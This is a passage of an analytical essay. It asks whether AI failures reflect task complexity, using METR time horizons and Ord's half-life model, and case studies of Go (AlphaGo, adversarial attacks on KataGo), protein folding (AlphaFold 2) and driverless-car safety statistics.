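Why do models fail more often on longer tasks? Perhaps long tasks contain harder problems. Or perhaps they only contain more of the same, so that a model has more chances to go wrong, as in the constant-error model of Tower of Hanoi. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample:

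P(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

A model with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, even if the second day's work is no harder than the first's. If models fail long tasks for this reason, their failures are not evidence that long tasks are more complex than short ones.

Ord found that this curve fitted the results of Kwa and colleagues about as well as their own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The curve also implies that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise.

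The prediction did much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The measured value was 27. The table compares Ord's curve with METR's type of curve drawn through the two measured horizons:

| Human time | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
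| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Compared with a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 seems to fail too often on short tasks and too rarely on long ones.

Measurement error could account for much of this. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the lowest value would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the reported 27. METR also warns that its 80% figure is not an independent measurement. Its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on the longest tasks flatten the whole curve, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

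Errors in the human times also bias the comparison. A March analysis by METR (2026) suggests that correcting them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon would then be 202 minutes and the 80% horizon 32 minutes, so the ratio of the second to the first would be 0.16 instead of 0.09. The estimates are uncertain enough to allow a 60% cut and a 50% rise, which would bring the ratio to 0.35 and remove the mismatch.

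If the mismatch is real, the most likely cause is a mixture of tasks. Ord notes that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and that averaging over them produces a flatter curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose a model has a half-life of 20 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its 80% horizon is about 28 minutes and its 50% horizon is about five and a quarter hours, close to the values for Opus 4.5. In that case, the kind of task matters a great deal, and a single half-life for the model doesn't show this.

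Figures from real work fit this explanation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents succeeded alone on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, giving about 21%. Success varied more between kinds of work than between these two lengths. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's benchmark, because real work is messier.

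A model's failure rate might also really fall as a task goes on, perhaps because it makes most of its mistakes while working out what the task is, or because it notices and repairs later ones. People's success rates also fall more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. METR's testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier errors, though a mixture of strong and weak testers would produce the same curve.

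Separating these explanations would require many tasks of one kind that differ only in length. METR's collection was too small for that. METR estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed.

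## Three single problems: Go, protein structure prediction and driving

METR's time horizons average over many kinds of work, so they help little in explaining why any one task is hard. Playing the board game Go, predicting protein shapes and driving have long been studied as separate problems. Machines now do a large part of each, though people have called all three too complex for them.

### Go on a board of any size

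In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The formal problem is to decide whether a given player can force a win from a given position on an *n* × *n* board.

Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* that deciding who wins from a given Go position on an n-by-n board is PSPACE-hard. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that the problem is complete for exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can solve it, whether or not P equals NP. His theorem depends on which rules of Go are used.

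Robson's proof is for Go under Japanese rules, which differ from Chinese rules on repetition. In a situation called a ko, the players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever. Japanese rules forbid only the immediate recapture, so a game with several kos can still return to an earlier position. Chinese rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, theorists knew only that Go under other rules than the Japanese is PSPACE-hard and can be solved with exponential memory. The claim that Go under Chinese rules has no fast general method therefore still relied on the unproved assumption that P and PSPACE differ.

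A ban on repetition ensures that every game ends, but it may make the winner harder to determine. A move's legality depends on all earlier positions, of which there can be exponentially many. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, made the first progress on this question in more than forty years. In their version, the input includes a small circuit that checks whether a given position has already occurred. They prove that this version is complete for exponential space, so it also has no polynomial-time method. The complexity of the version without the circuit remains open.

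The positions in such proofs are unlike those in ordinary games. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved the theorem about *n* × *n* chess, doubted that players could easily reach the positions in their proof from a reasonable start. Players can reach Bläser and Czerner's positions through legal moves, but they would have to cooperate and play very oddly. Bob Hearn, who had spent a fair amount of time on the Chinese-rules problem, wrote on a mailing list that he didn't think such results were relevant to computer Go.

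### What AlphaGo did instead of solving the game

Before 2016, people usually explained Go's difficulty by counting its possible games or positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves per turn at about 250 and the length of a game at about 150 moves, which gives 250<sup>150</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>360</sup>, possible games. *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (Jasiek, 2016) quotes a count by John Tromp and others of about 2.08 × 10<sup>170</sup> positions, far fewer than the number of games. Neither number measures how much work a good method needs.

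Perfect play in Go is still far out of reach. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) calculated the exact result of perfect play under Chinese rules for boards of up to 30 points. Their program solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes, compared with 5.25 hours for the previous best program, but they had no solution for the 1 × 19 board. The repetition rule also changes some results. On the 4 × 7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the simpler ko rule but wins by only 12 under the Chinese rule.

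DeepMind's AlphaGo estimated good moves without solving the game. Its policy network first learned from 30 million positions to predict expert players' moves, and its predictions were correct 57% of the time. A second version improved by playing against earlier copies of itself. A value network then learned to predict the winner from a position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions, so they generated 30 million new games and used one position from each.

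To choose a move, AlphaGo repeated three steps many times:

1. Follow a line of moves, preferring those that have gone well so far and those that the policy network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.
2. On reaching a new position, average the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.
3. Add this average to the record of every move on the line.

It then played the move it had tried most often. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had in its match against Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Hassabis (2016) noted in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that many people had expected this to take another decade. The match used Chinese rules, so Robson's theorem did not apply even to the *n* × *n* version of the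 game.

The demonstration for Go therefore holds at step 2, at least under Japanese rules, but fails at step 3. As in chess, the ordinary board has one fixed size, and a player only has to make better moves than the opponent to win. A rough approximation of the optimal solution was enough to beat the best human players, although Silver and colleagues had described Go as having "an optimal solution so complex it appears infeasible to directly approximate".

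Some people still argued that computational hardness would keep human jobs safe. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that people working on computationally hard problems need never fear a lack of work. Branwen replies that chess and Go are hard in this sense, and that computers had already overtaken people at both.

### Positions that strong programs misjudge

The networks' estimates can be badly wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The program won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at a setting well above human strength, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, while KataGo fails to detect the danger. The program still won 72% of games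 when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts have learned this method and can use it without a computer.

KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- *Practice positions.* The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but newly trained attackers beat it. One induced it to give away two stones that it could not recapture, because the move would have repeated an earlier position.
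- *Nine rounds of attack and defence.* A new attacker won 81% of games at a moderate level of search, after training with less than 5% of the defender's computation.
- *A different design.* A vision transformer replaced the convolutional network, but similar attacks still worked. The inductive bias of convolutional networks was therefore not the main cause.

These failures may not show that Go is complex. Wang and colleagues point out that any program must have weak spots because perfect play is intractable. But a player who has seen the ring trick can easily defend against it, so these are not the positions that make perfect play hard. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots. If they are right, the failures reflect a weakness of the training method and are not evidence about how much computation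 the positions require.

Another example is the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. Beginners learn to read ladders in their first weeks, but ELF OpenGo, a program that beat top professionals, often misplayed them. Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp had proved that deciding whether a group can escape a ladder is PSPACE-complete when the board can be any size. Their proof depends on elaborate ladders that never arise in a beginner's game, so it doesn't show that this complexity caused ELF OpenGo's mistakes.

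Exact answers are sometimes possible even on the full board. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 solved problems about whether a group of stones can survive. The solvers succeeded by proving that most of the board did not affect the outcome.

### Protein folding and Levinthal's estimate

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work, so they wanted to predict it from the sequence. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, credits AlphaGo with showing that the techniques were ready for scientific problems like this one.

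In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal made a famous estimate of the number of possible shapes. Suppose that each of 100 residues can take three positions relative to its neighbour. The chain then has

3<sup>100</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>

possible shapes. A chain that tried 10<sup>13</sup> of them every second would need about 10<sup>27</sup> years to try them all, yet real proteins commonly fold within seconds.

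Levinthal concluded that proteins do not fold by random search. His estimate is not evidence that the right shape is hard to find, because 300 trials would be enough if each residue could settle into its position independently. Real residues do affect one another, but in 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that even a small energy penalty for wrong local positions would reduce the search to a realistic time.

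### Folding on a grid

A stronger argument comes from the hydrophobic-polar model, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985. It represents a protein as a string of H units, which avoid water, and P units, which don't. A fold places the string on a grid, with at most one unit per point and consecutive units on adjacent points. Each pair of H units that are adjacent on the grid but not in the string lowers the energy by 1. The problem is to decide whether some fold has an energy at or below a given value.

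Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the example HPPH. With the direction of the first link fixed, this string can take nine shapes on a flat grid. Two are squares that mirror each other, in which the string's ends touch and the energy is −1. The other seven have an energy of 0.

In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that the problem is NP-complete on a three-dimensional grid. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved the same for a two-dimensional grid by a reduction from the Hamiltonian circuit problem. Their proof gives each point of a network a code, chosen so that how much two codes differ shows whether their points are linked. The resulting strings encode route-finding problems, and there is no reason to expect natural proteins to resemble them.

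Approximation helps somewhat. Hart's *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* describes a fast method that guarantees at least three-eighths of the largest possible number of contacts. But *Spatial codes and the hardness of string folding problems* proves that in a related model, even coming within some fixed factor of the best fold is NP-hard.

Real proteins fold quickly, which counts against reading these theorems as evidence about proteins, much as how quickly children see counts against the formal versions of vision. Fraenkel, the mathematician behind the chess theorem, also proved a folding model NP-complete. He noted that a protein reaches its final shape in about a second, while simulating a billionth of a second took 150 hours on a large 1980s computer. At that rate, simulating a full second would have taken 17 million years.

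*Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein* concludes that natural proteins cannot fold by searching for the lowest possible energy, although the shape they reach may often have that energy. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* instead concludes, usefully for anyone designing a predictor, that a fast energy-minimising method must exploit properties specific to proteins, unless every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution.

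### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used information that the grid models leave out. Jumper and colleagues described it in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). Given a sequence, it works roughly as follows:

1. Search databases for related sequences, usually from other species, and line them up. If residues 12 and 80 touch, a change in one that would spoil the fit often occurs together with a change in the other. Pairs that change together are therefore likely to be close in space.
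2. Pass the aligned sequences through a network that repeatedly revises its estimates of how each pair of residues is related.
3. Turn these estimates into positions for all the atoms, then feed the result back into the network for further correction.
4. Report how reliable the prediction is for each residue.

The network learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It didn't need to minimise an energy function over all possible shapes.

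Every two years, a contest called CASP tests prediction methods on proteins whose structures are known to the organisers but not yet public. Its main score averages the percentages of residues that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 across.) At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and 87.0 on the hardest targets. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

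This result is consistent with the theorems, which concern exact minimum energies for every possible string, most of which no organism has ever produced. AlphaFold 2 gives approximate shapes for natural proteins and cannot prove that any shape has the lowest energy. Its accuracy dropped considerably when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from, as one would expect if it depends on evidence from evolution. Kjos-Hanssen (2025), in *Concatenative nonmonotonicity and optimal links in HP protein folding models*, still studies the grid model as mathematics and sees no conflict between the model's NP-completeness and AlphaFold's success.

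So the demonstration for proteins fails at step 1 because the formal problem is different from the biologists' task. Step 2 holds if P and NP differ. Step 3 also fails because no one has shown that natural sequences contain the hard cases.

Folding also looks like a complex system in Loosemore's sense, because a protein's shape comes from thousands of atoms acting on one another. AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape without calculating those interactions moment by moment. With enough past outcomes to learn from, an engineer may therefore be able to predict the outcome of such a process even if they can't derive it from the rules its parts follow.

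### What remains unsolved about proteins

A protein's final shape doesn't show how the chain folded into it. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate, atom by atom, the folding of twelve small, fast-folding proteins. As of 2026, no one has a general method for doing this with large or slow-folding proteins, and predicting folding pathways remains an open problem.

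Many proteins also move between several shapes, and some proteins, or long stretches of them, have no stable shape. In *AlphaFold2 Fails to Predict Protein Fold Switching*, Chakravarty and Porter (2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins that have two known folds. In 94% of cases, it found only one of the two. DeepMind also acknowledged in its 2024 article on AlphaFold 3 that such models typically predict static structures, not how molecules behave in solution.

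These failures could come from a shortage of suitable data, since the training structures are mostly single snapshots of stable proteins. BioEmu, a Microsoft model published in 2025, learned partly from simulations of moving proteins and generates many plausible shapes for each sequence. If more data of this kind steadily improved the results, a data shortage would be the better explanation. But if the improvement stopped, that alone would not show that predicting motion needs an infeasible amount of computation.

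### Driving has no complete formal statement

No one has fully formalized good driving, but researchers have formalized parts of the task. John Canny and John Reif proved in 1987 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a point with limited speed can get past moving obstacles on a flat surface. Their problem allows any number of obstacles and requires an exact answer, but a driver who sees no safe gap can usually slow down and wait.

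Other parts of driving are easy to compute once someone has stated them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a rule for the gap between two cars. If both travel at speed *v*, the safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*).

Here *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* is how hard it might accelerate before it responds, *b* is the least braking it will then apply, and *B* is the hardest the front car can brake. At 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds and *a*, *b* and *B* equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 40 metres.

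A computer can apply this formula in far less than a millionth of a second. The difficult parts are recognising that the object ahead is a car and predicting what its driver might do. No comparable formula defines a courteous merge or the right response to a police officer's wave. Without a complete statement of the problem, nobody can prove a theorem about it, so the demonstration stops at step 1 and the remaining evidence is statistical.

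### How many miles a safety claim needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as people. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Suppose a fleet drives *m* miles without causing a death, and let *r* be its true rate of deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of such a clean record is

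(1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*rm*</sup>.

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than the human one, this chance must be at most 5% when *r* equals the human rate. Therefore

*m* = ln 20 / *r* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

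Less serious events require far fewer miles because they are more common:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The calculation treats the cars as unchanged, but companies update their software every few weeks, so a long record may describe a system that no longer exists. The miles also have to be driven in conditions similar to those behind the human rate. A clean record on quiet streets, for example, would be weak evidence of safety on motorways at night.

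### Crash data from driverless cars

The most detailed published data come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's record up to January 2025 with that of human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. No type of crash was significantly more common for them than for human drivers.

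The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Waymo employees wrote it. Outsiders can check part of it, because the US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes and publishes the reports. The crash figures for human drivers are less certain, because many drivers never report minor crashes and the researchers had to correct for this.

Serious injuries were so rare that their confidence interval is wide, and deaths are rarer still. By September 2025 Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles, less than half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Whether such a death counts against the driverless car depends on whether the measure is involvement or blame. The human rate of 1.09 includes every death, regardless of blame.

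The miles came from parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin that Waymo had mapped in detail. The comparison covered ordinary streets, not motorways, where Waymo only began offering trips to the public in November 2025. Waymo can also suspend service in bad weather, and its cars can ask remote staff for advice when a situation is unclear. The figures are good evidence that safe driving under these conditions doesn't need an infeasible amount of computation, but much weaker evidence about driving anywhere in any weather, which is what people usually mean when they call driving complex.

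### Rare situations: complexity or missing data?

The driverless-car failures that attract attention are mostly unusual. In October 2023 another driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that some cars blocked the road while they waited.

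The right response in each case can be stated in one sentence: a car should not drive on with a person under it, should stop for a school bus with its stop sign out, and should take turns with other cars when the traffic lights are off. None of these responses needs heavy computation. The difficulty could still be conceptual if driving requires thousands of such rules with little in common.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers how such a list would affect safety, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and a car can handle each kind only after a car in the fleet has encountered it.

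| Miles driven by the fleet | Kinds not yet met | Average distance between unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 miles |
| 100 million | about 3,700 | 27,000 miles |
| 500 million | about 67 | 1.5 million miles |

In this example, driving more miles mostly solves the problem, but the problem would last much longer if some kinds of case were a thousand times rarer than others. People manage with far less experience. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year covers only about 600,000 in a lifetime. They must be relying on general knowledge about people, objects and rules instead of meeting every case.

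Scaling results support the idea that data are at least part of the problem. Baniodeh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained Waymo models of many sizes on about 500,000 hours of driving. The error in predicting road users' movements fell as a power law as computation grew, and driving in simulation also improved. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that adding a small number of examples of a rare situation considerably improved performance there.

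However, average prediction error is a poor guide to rare events. If one mile in a million contains something strange, a model could fail on all of those miles and its average error would barely change. An improvement in one situation is also consistent with a long list of unrelated rules, because each rule might need its own examples. KataGo, for example, was trained against ring-shaped groups and still lost to variations that people find no harder to handle.

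In a better experiment, researchers would leave some kinds of situation out of the training data, train models on more and more of the other kinds, and measure how well the models handle the missing ones. Steady improvement would mean that the situations share rules a model can learn, so the failures came from gaps in the data. Little improvement, even with far more data, would suggest either a long list of special cases or a learning method that misses what the situations have in common. Trying several very different methods would help tell these two explanations apart.

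### The three cases compared

| | Go | Protein structure | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal problem | Who wins on an *n* × *n* board | Lowest-energy fold on a grid | None for the whole task |
| Proof of hardness | Exponential time, under Japanese rules | NP-complete | Only for isolated parts |
| Achievement | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 | Median score of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020 | Fewer injury crashes than people in selected areas by 2025 |
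| Where the demonstration fails | Step 3 | Steps 1 and 3 | Step 1 |
| Still unsolved | Perfect play, some easy positions | Pathways, moving structures | Driving anywhere in any weather |

Machines mastered Go first, although it has the strongest hardness proof of the three problems, and driving has taken the longest despite having the weakest formal evidence of hardness. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are evidence against using a problem's complexity class to forecast when machines will master it.

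The supply of experience fits the order better. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. AlphaFold 2 had to rely on structures that laboratories had slowly measured, though each measurement gave a fairly clear answer. Developers of driverless cars cannot safely stage thousands of real accidents, and simulators reproduce only behaviour that someone has recorded or thought of. The consequences of mistakes also differ. People called AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol a triumph even though it lost one of the five games, while a taxi company is held responsible for a single bad decision in millions of miles.
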